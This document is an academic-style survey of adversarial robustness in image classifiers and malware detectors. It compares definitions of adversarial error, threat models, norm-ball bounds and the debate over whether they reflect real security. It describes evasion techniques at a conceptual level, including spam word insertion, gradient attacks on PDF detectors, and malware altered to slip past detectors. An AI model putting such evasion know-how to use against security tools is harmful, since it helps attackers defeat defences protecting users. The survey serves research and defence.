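# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers and malware detectors, and the labels it is measured against

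## Classifiers, attackers and the answer a prediction is checked against

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image recognition, where a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for another animal. They have also studied it in malware detection, where the people who write harmful programs (viruses, ransomware, spyware) have a financial incentive to evade the detector. Measuring robustness in either field means counting wrong answers, which requires knowing the right ones. People can label a picture by looking at it, but they can't label a program that way, so researchers rely on the verdicts of antivirus products, experts' reports and tests of what the program does.

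### Training, testing and the reference label

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the ten digits, a list of animals, or "malicious" and "harmless". Developers gather labeled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly its outputs fit the labels. Many classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which chain simple calculations in layers and can have millions of these internal numbers.

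Developers then test the classifier on examples not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the classifier's output matches the label. After testing, developers deploy the classifier on new inputs, which have no labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out this sequence as part of the standard vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

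The reference label of a test example, which many papers call ground truth, determines whether a prediction counts as correct. A person or an automated process supplies that label, so the accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels.

### What goes in: pixels and bytes

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number runs in whole steps from 0 to 255. Three collections of labelled images come up constantly in robustness research:

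- **MNIST** holds handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, recommend it to people who want to try out methods without much preparation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives the format as 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey.
- **CIFAR-10**, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describe, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them horse, deer, dog and ship.
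- **ImageNet** is a far larger collection of photographs, with categories as narrow as a single species of bird.

A CIFAR-10 image of a horse has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values. The classifier has to predict "horse" from these 3,072 numbers.

A program file is also a string of numbers between 0 and 255, called bytes. Developers of a malware detector first have to choose between dynamic analysis, which runs the program in a closed-off environment and records what it does, and static analysis, which examines the file without running it. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that dynamic analysis takes a lot of computation and that some malware can detect the test environment and behave differently there.

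Many static detectors work from a summary of the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark covering 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. These describe features such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 revealing strings or patterns appear, and details of the signing certificate. The labels come from counts of antivirus detections. The first 52 weeks of files form the training set and the last 12 form the test set, because malware keeps changing and detectors do worse on files newer than their training data.

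Raff and colleagues did not use the summary. Their network, MalConv, takes in the raw bytes, around two million of them. As pixel values in a photograph, 116 and 117 are almost identical shades, but as bytes in a program they may be the letters t and u or, in code for Intel-type processors, the start of two opposite instructions, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". MalConv therefore looks up each byte value in a table of learned vectors, so that the design does not treat 116 as close to 117.

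Classifiers learn whatever features separate the labels, whether or not those features are wanted. Raff and colleagues report that when the harmless examples came from a clean installation of Windows, detectors learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and did not generalise to files from other sources. An attacker can exploit this kind of gap between what a label means and what the classifier responds to.

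### What the attacker wants and knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most papers call the altered input an adversarial example. A poisoning attack instead damages the classifier during training, by adding doctored examples to the training data. Evasion leaves the training data and its labels unchanged, but it puts the correct label for the altered input in doubt.

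Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attacks by the mistake the attacker wants. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong label, such as "dog". The distinction disappears for a detector with two possible answers, because there is only one wrong answer for a piece of malware. The meaning of "targeted" varies across the literature. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, use it for attacks on particular samples or users, and call an attack that needs a specific wrong label "error-specific".

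Attackers also differ in what they know. A full-knowledge (white-box) attacker has the classifier's internal numbers and its training data, and can calculate which small changes will push the output furthest. A query-only (black-box) attacker can submit inputs and see the output, which is sometimes a confidence score and sometimes only a label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so this restriction is less of a handicap than it sounds. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows a network's design but not its training data. Biggio and Roli point out that every attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its makers trained it on pictures of animals, and anyone altering malware has to know whether the detector examines the file or its behaviour.

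Few real attackers have full knowledge. Researchers assume it anyway because a weak attack can make a weak classifier look strong. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a detector for malicious PDF documents that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built and then attacked in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried against one nonlinear classifier, and they attributed this to the classifier's complexity. But their attack was suited to simpler, linear classifiers. Other researchers then devised an attack that follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov used that attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

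### How far apart two images are

Anyone who wants to study small changes needs a number for "small". Subtract the original horse from the altered one, value by value, and 3,072 differences remain. A norm boils them down to a single figure, and the choice of norm matters a good deal. Compare an image in which every value has moved by 8 steps with an image in which one value has moved by 200:

| Measure | Every value moves 8 steps | One value moves 200 steps |
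|---|---|---|
| L∞: the largest single change | 8 | 200 |
| L2: square the changes, add them, take the root | about 443 | 200 |
| L1: add up the sizes of the changes | 24,576 | 200 |
| L0: count the values that changed | 3,072 | 1 |

By L∞ the first image is much the closer to the original. By the other three measures the second one is.

A common bound in L∞ is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The bound is written as a fraction because many papers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one step equal to 1/255. All 3,072 values may change at once, independently of each other. With up to 17 possibilities per value, the number of permitted versions of one small picture of a horse has about 3,780 digits. That is too many to try, so an attack searches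 for one that works.

For a program the same bound would mean very little, since a single step can turn an instruction into its opposite.

### Two origins

The field grew from two starting points, and the people at each were after different things.

The earlier group worked on spam. Statistical filters had worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a formal game in which each change to a message has a cost for the adversary and getting past the filter brings a gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that flips the filter's classification, and makes them only if their total cost is below the gain. The costs also reflect the fact that a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product.

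Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked at spammers who knew less. With no feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. If the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

Their labels came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to mark their own mail as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek let their filters block 10% of legitimate mail, which would be intolerable in a real inbox, and partly blamed the labels for the figure: users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, or "simply disagree about what constitutes 'spam'". So the trouble with reference labels was there almost from the start. (Biggio and Roli date the field from this spam work in 2004. Vassilev and colleagues trace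 early instances of evasion back to 1988.)

According to Biggio and Roli, the other origin was an attempt to interpret what image networks had learned, in which researchers looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed this as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays within the legal range for a pixel. The resulting changes were almost invisible, although the researchers had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. In one set of examples, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps out of 255.

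Random noise is far less effective than changes tailored to a network. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. Altered images also carried over between networks. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a second one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled the second. This helps the query-only attacker, who can build a substitute classifier and use it to develop altered inputs.

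Security researchers had independently arrived at much the same method. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they put online in 2017. Theorists are still trying to explain the weakness in image networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

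In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to withstand small changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Under this premise, every altered picture x + r has the same reference label as the original picture x.

### A horse and a program, each slightly altered

Go back to the horse. CIFAR-10 labels the photograph "horse" and the classifier agrees. An attacker moves the colour values, none of them by more than 8 steps, and the classifier now answers "deer". This is an error only if the altered picture still shows a horse. The quick way to settle that is to copy the label over from the original, trusting that a small change cannot matter. The slower way is to show people the altered picture, and then someone has to decide which people, how long they may look, and what to do if they disagree about an image 32 pixels wide. (Researchers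 do not even agree on what should count as an error here.)

A detector may flag a piece of ransomware, which encrypts its victims' files and demands payment for the key, but miss it after an attacker changes part of the file. The original file's label is "malicious", but copying that label to the changed file is riskier here, because a small change can break a program, and ransomware that no longer runs is harmless. Gilmer and colleagues therefore require the attacker to preserve the malware's intended function, but someone still has to check that the changed file does so. An antivirus product could classify the new file, but it is itself a detector, and the same change may have fooled it too. Running the file would show only what it did once, on one machine, and some malware hides its malicious behavior when it detects a test. An expert could analyze a file by hand, but doing this for a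 benchmark of three million files would be impractical.

Who can say, then, whether the picture still shows a horse, and who can say whether the file is still malware?

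## Three definitions of an adversarial error

Whether a classifier has made an adversarial error on an altered photograph of a horse depends on what its answer is compared with. This could be its answer for the original photograph, the right label for the original, or the right label for the altered one. Researchers have used all three comparisons, often under the same name, and according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) the field has no universally agreed definition.

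Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compare the three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They write h for the classifier, x for the original input, x' for the altered input, and c for the function that gives every input its true label. This c is an idealisation, a labelling oracle that is correct even on inputs no person has ever seen.

| Definition | x' is an error if | Risk with a budget of r |
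|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | Pr[some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ h(x)] |
| Corrupted instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | Pr[some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x)] |
| Error region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | Pr[some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x')] |

The risk is the probability (Pr) that an input x, drawn at random from those the classifier will meet, has at least one error x' within distance r. Such an x' counts even if a real attacker could not find it in a reasonable time. When r is zero, the attacker has to submit x itself, so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, and the prediction-change risk is zero. Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness as the average distance from a random original to its nearest error.

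The "error region" is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree. An attacker succeeds by moving an input into that set.

### When the definitions agree

The three definitions coincide under two assumptions. If the classifier labels x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If every permitted x' has the same true label as x, then c(x') = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that both assumptions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the definitions are nearly equivalent in practice.

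The assumption about the original fails whenever the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. Suppose it labels an unaltered image of a horse "deer", and a slight alteration changes the prediction to "horse". Prediction change counts this as an adversarial error, although the new prediction is correct. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of whether the original image should then count as the adversarial version of the altered one. Prediction change can also miss errors. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction has no adversarial errors under this definition.

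Szegedy and colleagues made the assumption about neighbours in 2013. Let q be the share of originals for which it fails, meaning that at least one permitted alteration changes the true label. For all other originals, corrupted instance and error region are the same test, so the two risks differ by at most q. If attackers may move each colour value by up to 8 steps, q is probably small for images of horses and deer. For malware, q is 1 if attackers may rewrite a program however they like, because they can always blank the file.

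### A worked example with three bits

In this example, an input is three bits, x1, x2 and x3. The true rule is c = x1 AND x2 AND x3, so the right answer is "yes" only when all three bits are 1. The classifier has learned h = x1 AND x2, which ignores x3. The starting input is x = (1,1,1), for which both c and h give "yes".

If x3 is flipped, the right answer becomes "no", but the classifier still answers "yes". This isn't an error under the prediction-change definition, because the classifier's answer hasn't changed, or under the corrupted-instance definition, because that answer matches the old label. It is an error only under the error-region definition. The equivalent for images is a handwritten 3 that someone alters until it is plainly an 8, but that the classifier still labels "3". A failure in which the right answer changes and the classifier's doesn't is called an invariance error.

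Flipping x1 instead changes both the correct answer and the classifier's answer to "no". The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as an error, but the error-region definition doesn't. Similarly, if someone removes the encryption routine from a piece of ransomware and the detector then correctly calls the file harmless, the first two of these definitions still count the change as a successful evasion.

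The definitions can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and the attacker may flip one bit. Counting through them gives:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c itself (always right) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| "No" to everything | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

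A classifier that is always right does best only in the last column, though it should do best in all three. In the other two, a classifier that ignores its input does best.

Pascale Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), proves that for every rule of this AND type, not just the three-bit one, answering "no" to everything has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule, given uniformly random inputs and one flip. With k conditions, the true rule's risk is (k+1)/2^k. For 20 conditions that is about 1 in 50,000, so the problem hardly matters for long rules. But if the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, every flip changes it, and the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

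### Longer rules, and a bound for any classifier

Diochnos and colleagues used rules of the same kind, called monotone conjunctions, to see how far apart the definitions drift. A monotone conjunction answers "yes" when every variable on some list equals 1. Write |h| for the length of the classifier's list and |c| for the length of the true one. With uniformly random inputs, the average number of flips needed for a prediction change is |h|/2 plus a tiny remainder, and for a corrupted instance it lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Neither range depends on the true rule. For the error region the number depends on whichever list is shorter: it is at least a sixteenth of that length and at most that length plus one. (If h and c are identical it is infinite, because there is no error to reach.)

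They then ran learning algorithms on 100-bit inputs, with 500 runs for each of 30 lengths of the true list. One algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 variables on its list and removes any variable that equals 0 in a "yes" example. When the true list has 20 variables, a random input satisfies it about once in a million times. The 7,232 training examples then almost never include a "yes", so the classifier keeps all 100 variables and in effect labels every input "no".

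The classifier is nearly perfect by ordinary accuracy. It also looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, since an attacker needs about 50 flips to make it answer "yes". Its robustness is only about 10 flips under the error-region definition, because that many flips change the right answer to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The two common definitions therefore overstate its robustness by a factor of five. A second algorithm, which never puts more than eight variables on its list, showed almost no gap between the definitions for true lists of 20 to 99 variables, because the classifier's list is then the shorter one and all three measures depend on its length.

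The other main result holds for any classifier on any classification task whose inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If the classifier starts with an error rate of 1%, then for large n an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error-region risk to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. Raising the risk to 99% takes about twice as many. Diochnos and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker bound for reaching 50%, 1.52√n, that holds for every n.

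The error region contains 1% of all strings, and with r flips the attacker can reach it from any string within distance r. The proof uses an older theorem, which shows that the sets that grow most slowly when their neighbours are added are balls, meaning all strings within some distance of a centre. If the centre is the string of all zeros, a string's distance from it is its number of 1s. In a random string that number averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A ball holding 1% of strings ends about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and a ball holding half of them ends at the average. Growing from the first ball to the second therefore takes 2.33 × √n/2 flips, or just under 1.17√n. An error region of any other shape grows at least as fast.

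The bound applies to uniformly random bit strings and reveals little directly about photographs, as Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge. A uniformly random grid of pixels looks like television static, and real pictures occupy a minute part of the space of possible grids. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class of picture occupies, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures. That volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, which breaks the assumptions behind this family of proofs, so the bound doesn't explain why a network confuses a horse with a deer. Attacks on their 192 networks nevertheless got easier at higher resolution, and they leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

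### The case for the error-region definition

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. The argument for it can be put in three premises:

1. An error is a wrong answer about the input that the classifier has in front of it.
2. In an evasion attack, that input is x'.
3. The right answer about x' is c(x').

Together these give h(x') ≠ c(x').

Premise 1 seems safe for anything called an error, though someone who cares mainly about stability could reject it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of understanding robustness, as faithfulness to the truth and as insensitivity to corruption of the input. Insensitivity is reasonable to measure, but a classifier that gives every input the same answer does best on it and would be useless as a malware detector.

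Premise 2 does not hold for every task, because sometimes the wanted label is that of the original from which the input was made. If a smudge turns a 3 into an 8 in a handwritten postcode, a sorting machine should still read it as 3, because the letter should go where the sender intended. The term "corrupted instance" suits this kind of task, which is to recover the label of a clean original from a damaged copy. A smudge can be convincing enough that no machine could recover the 3, and the corrupted-instance risk includes such unavoidable errors. In malware detection, the label should describe the edited file, not the original, because the edited file is the one that will run on the victim's computer. For photographs, the right label depends on what the classifier is for, though most benchmarks only test whether it identifies what the picture shows.

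Premise 3 is the weakest because it assumes that c has a value everywhere, and some altered images show nothing in particular. Diochnos and colleagues mention a study with images so confusing that people with little time to look could plausibly have answered "I do not know". The definition does not settle whether a classifier that answers "dog" to such an image has made a mistake. Even if the oracle can reply that no label applies, someone must still decide whether to count every answer as wrong, count none as wrong, or discard the image. The problem is a little easier for programs, since "harmless" is a fair label for a file that no longer runs.

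So the argument holds wherever x' has a definite label of its own. The three-bit table also supports it, because a measure under which a classifier that is always right has errors measures something other than error.

### The missing label

The usual practical objection to the error-region definition is that c(x'), the true label of the altered input, is unavailable. A test set has labels for its original inputs but not for the attacker's altered versions. Wang and colleagues call the definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and use the corrupted-instance definition instead.

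Most of the field does the same. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines a successful untargeted attack as one where the classifier's output for x' differs from y, the label of the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise defines robust risk using the neighbourhood of each clean input and that input's label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out all three definitions and score their networks using the corrupted-instance definition.

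Diochnos and colleagues reply that a definition is distinct from a method of estimating what it defines. When an evaluator cannot determine c(x'), they can use the original label instead, and should treat the result as an approximation. That seems right, and the quantity q from above bounds the approximation's error. But the evaluator then needs evidence that q is small for the changes in question, and that evidence cannot come from the original labels.

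Having people check the altered images afterwards helps only in part, because it removes false alarms but doesn't find missed errors. An attack program searches for changes that push the classifier's answer away from y. If a person then looks at the successful images and finds that some really do show something else, the evaluator can strike those out. These are the x1 flips in the example. The person never sees the x3 flips, because the classifier's answer didn't change and the attack program discarded them as failures.

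Checking every permitted version of even one small image of a horse is infeasible because there are far too many. Estimating the corrupted-instance risk means searching the same set, but the search only requires running the classifier, which takes little compute.

### Two related proposals

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives a stricter definition. It compares the classifier with a reference classifier g, which for pictures would be human vision. An alteration counts as adversarial only if the classifier agreed with g on the original, g gives the altered version the same label as before, and the classifier now disagrees with g. Mistakes on unaltered inputs count towards the ordinary error rate, and adversarial risk measures the extra error the attacker causes. Neither flip in the three-bit example counts as adversarial, since both change the true answer.

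Suggala and colleagues were responding to results that seemed to prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two inputs lie close together and have different labels. A classifier that gets both right has to change its answer over a short distance, which makes it fragile under the prediction-change definition. They showed that the conflict disappears under their own definition. If g is the best possible classifier, then minimising ordinary risk plus any multiple λ of their adversarial risk also yields a best possible classifier.

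With the original label as the standard, the same holds only under a margin condition, which requires that almost no input has a neighbour within the attacker's reach with a different most likely label. The three-bit rule violates this condition. If the training objective is ordinary error plus λ times the extra corrupted-instance error that the attacker causes, the perfect classifier scores λ/2 and a classifier that always answers "no" scores 1/8. Minimizing this objective would therefore select the useless classifier over the perfect one when λ exceeds 1/4.

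Suggala and colleagues also tried it on 100,000 artificial points in two squares, where label noise made 30% the lowest achievable error rate. The trained classifier achieved that rate as long as the attacker's reach stayed within the margin, but its error could rise above 30% when the reach was longer. They also constructed classifiers that are accurate but not robust, with ordinary error within two percentage points of the best possible and adversarial risk, by their own definition, of at least 95%.

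Suggala and colleagues give up the invariance error. Many people would accept that for pictures, but it is a real loss for malware. Suppose an attacker adds something malicious to a harmless program, and the detector still labels it harmless. The true label has changed, but only the error-region definition counts this as an adversarial error. Suggala and colleagues' definition, prediction change and corrupted instance all exclude it.

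Gourdeau and colleagues also chose the error-region definition, which requires the classifier to match the truth at every point within the attacker's reach. They call this definition "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball". They stress that either risk can be larger, and the table above includes an example of each.

They also showed how the choice of definition makes learning harder. Suppose the true rule is either "answer x1" or "answer x2", and x1 equals x2 in all the training data. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and more such examples won't distinguish them. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree, so whatever the learner picks will have an error-region risk of at least 1/2 against one of them. Something like this happened to the malware detectors that learned to recognise "from Microsoft". Gourdeau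 and colleagues extended the argument to every nontrivial class of rules, showing that no algorithm can guarantee robustness against even a single flipped bit without assumptions about the data distribution.

Such assumptions make learning possible within limits. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random inputs, a manageable number of examples is enough if the number of bits the attacker can flip is proportional to log n, but not if it grows faster than that. One way around this limit is to let the learner request the label of any input, including altered ones, but this again requires someone who can supply c(x').

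In Gourdeau's thesis, the choice of definition depends on the problem. Boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that copying the original image's label to the altered one is mostly safe, but some threes in MNIST could easily be turned into eights. How often the copied label is wrong depends on what the attacker may change.

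## Which changes an attacker may make

Every robustness figure depends on the permitted set, which is the altered versions of an input that an evaluation's rules let the attacker submit. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. It classified 86.8% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 49.0% when the attacker could make changes of that kind. Accuracy was 4.8% when the attacker could instead warp the picture slightly, and 1.0% when the attacker could use whichever of four kinds of change worked.

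Adding inputs to the permitted set can raise the risk but never lower it. So a classifier that fails within a small set also fails within any larger set that contains it, but robustness within the small set doesn't guarantee robustness within the larger one.

### Five kinds of permitted change

Gilmer and colleagues sort permitted sets by where the attacker's starting point comes from and what has to be true of the result.

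| Kind | Starting point | Requirement | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A random draw from the data | No person can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving | A random draw from the data | It still shows the same particular thing | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | The attacker's choice | It seems genuine to a person | Disguise worn past security guards |
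| Content-constrained | The attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | The attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone with face unlocking |

In the boxing case, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight.

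In the disguise case, a site has banned a group of people. Cameras compare faces with a list, and guards watch for suspicious behaviour but don't know the banned faces. The group only needs to get one member in, so it can pick whoever is easiest to disguise. The disguise only has to look like some ordinary face. Gilmer and colleagues also consider an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant, but they admit that this case needs extra assumptions, such as a device that doesn't answer aloud and a listener who might become suspicious.

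Spammers and malware authors can write their material from scratch, as long as the spam still promotes its product and the malware still works. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything, because no one else is watching.

Whether an attacker can choose the starting point can matter more than how much they can change it. Suppose an attack works on 1% of starting points. An attacker who has to use a random one fails 99% of the time, while an attacker who can choose needs to find only one that works.

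If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. Most research on defences assumes the opposite order, in which the defender builds one classifier and attackers then adapt to it.

### The security argument for norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture and may change it in any way that keeps the norm of the change below a fixed bound. Many of these papers cited security as the reason for the work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

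1. An attacker has to keep people from noticing that the input is altered.
2. People don't notice a change with a small norm.
3. Therefore, a classifier that resists every change inside a small norm ball is more secure.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They imply that every change inside the ball is available to the attacker, but the defender needs to know that the attacker has no useful changes outside it. That requires the converse of premise 2, that every change people fail to notice has a small norm.

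### Do attackers need to go unnoticed?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and they couldn't find a compelling one. They also went through the examples that defence papers had used. The most common was a stop sign with alterations so slight that people see nothing wrong but a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could just put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no expertise and works in any light. (Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.)

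Another example was a cheque that a bank's machine misreads as a larger sum. The bank will reverse the payment once a teller compares the picture of the cheque with the amount paid, so an old-fashioned forgery that also fools the teller may work better for the attacker. Likewise, a driver who tricks a traffic camera into misreading a number plate may only prompt a person to look at the photograph.

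Changes that are hard to see still help an attacker, who can deny them more easily and may be able to keep using them for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will often settle for a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues found no case in 2018 that required the change to be invisible, though they acknowledge that one may still turn up.

The premise that an attacker makes only small changes to an existing input is hard to make sense of for malware. A malware author needs a working program, and nobody compares its bytes with those of an "original". Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless found at least two defence papers that limited the attacker to changing a few entries in the detector's feature vector. They consider it implausible that a malware author would start from a random file in the training data and keep the changes small by the defender's measure.

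### Is a small norm the same as an unnoticed change?

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures the change is large in every norm. If the left half of a 32 by 32 picture is black and the right half is white, a shift to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 colour values change by 255 steps each. The L∞ distance is 255, about 32 times the common bound of 8. The L2 distance is about 2,500, more than five times the distance from changing every value in the picture by 8 steps.

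Pictures at equal distances from an original can look very different from one another, so a bigger bound doesn't solve this. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of such pictures by the image researchers Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik, in which some changes are obvious and others are hard to spot. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

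More recent attacks show the same mismatch. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (*How stealthy is stealthy?*, 2025) compared four query-only attacks that made a network classify cats as dogs. All four had the same L∞ bound of 0.1, which let them change each pixel value by up to about 25 steps out of 255. In a survey of 127 people about how altered the pictures looked, some attacks were much harder to notice than others.

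So premise 2 is safe only for very small bounds, and its converse is false.

### Does resistance inside the ball improve security?

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a defence for MNIST by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it under its own rules, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit and required only that the digit stay clearly readable. When they altered the background but left the digit and a narrow margin around it unchanged, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across the picture, which requires no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six attempts to produce an error.

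A larger ball would not have been a good remedy. The altered digits were so far from the originals that a ball big enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, for which the original label would have been wrong.

Defences can also increase a classifier's errors on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker keeps submitting ordinary inputs, unchanged, until the classifier gets one wrong. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 5.2% of unaltered pictures, and a network trained against L∞ changes misclassified 13.2%. An attacker submitting random pictures would therefore need about 19 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about 8 in the L∞-trained one.

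Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with this part of it in a separate passage. He argues that the error rate on a random test set is a poor guide to security, because it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many classifiers. A single step along the gradient finds an error for most undefended networks, even though the errors found this way take up zero volume in the space of possible images. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness should therefore depend on how often attacks are expected. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

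The same arithmetic works for Laidlaw and colleagues' networks. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The ordinary network gets 94.8% of unaltered pictures right and essentially none of the attacked ones. The network trained against L∞ changes therefore does better overall if

86.8(1 − p) + 49.0p > 94.8(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 14%. If the attackers warp pictures instead, the threshold is 62.5%, and if they can use whichever of the four kinds of change works, it is 89%. Goodfellow is right that the trade can be worth making, but how good a trade it is depends heavily on getting the permitted set right.

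### The norm ball as a minimal test

Norm balls are easier to justify as a toy problem than by the security argument. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors originally proposed them as a toy problem that would be easy to score and might have a solution that carried over to harder problems.

Attacks limited to small changes are easy to score because a program can give the original picture's label to every picture close enough to it. Nobody has a comparable automatic method for labelling pictures farther from the original.

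A failure on the toy problem is also informative. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change may make an invisible one, so a network that fails inside a tiny norm ball also fails against that attacker. Passing the test is much less informative because, contrary to hopes, solutions mostly haven't carried over. The best defences were essentially those that trained directly on the norm-ball test, and they didn't generalise to other kinds of change.

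Norm balls are also useful outside security, because they let researchers study why a network changes its answer when no person would. Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later matter for security. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to this work, but they ask researchers to give their actual reason for studying small changes instead of citing a security threat they haven't examined, which seems fair.

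### Distances closer to human vision

Gilmer and colleagues suggested using a better measure of how different two pictures look and testing with kinds of change that the defender had not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both.

Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), comes from earlier work by Richard Zhang and colleagues. It compares two pictures by their effects inside an image network. The network processes both pictures, and the outputs of its layers are rescaled and strung together into one long vector, φ(x), for each picture. The distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the vectors:

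d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The permitted set contains every picture whose LPIPS distance from the original is at most a fixed bound.

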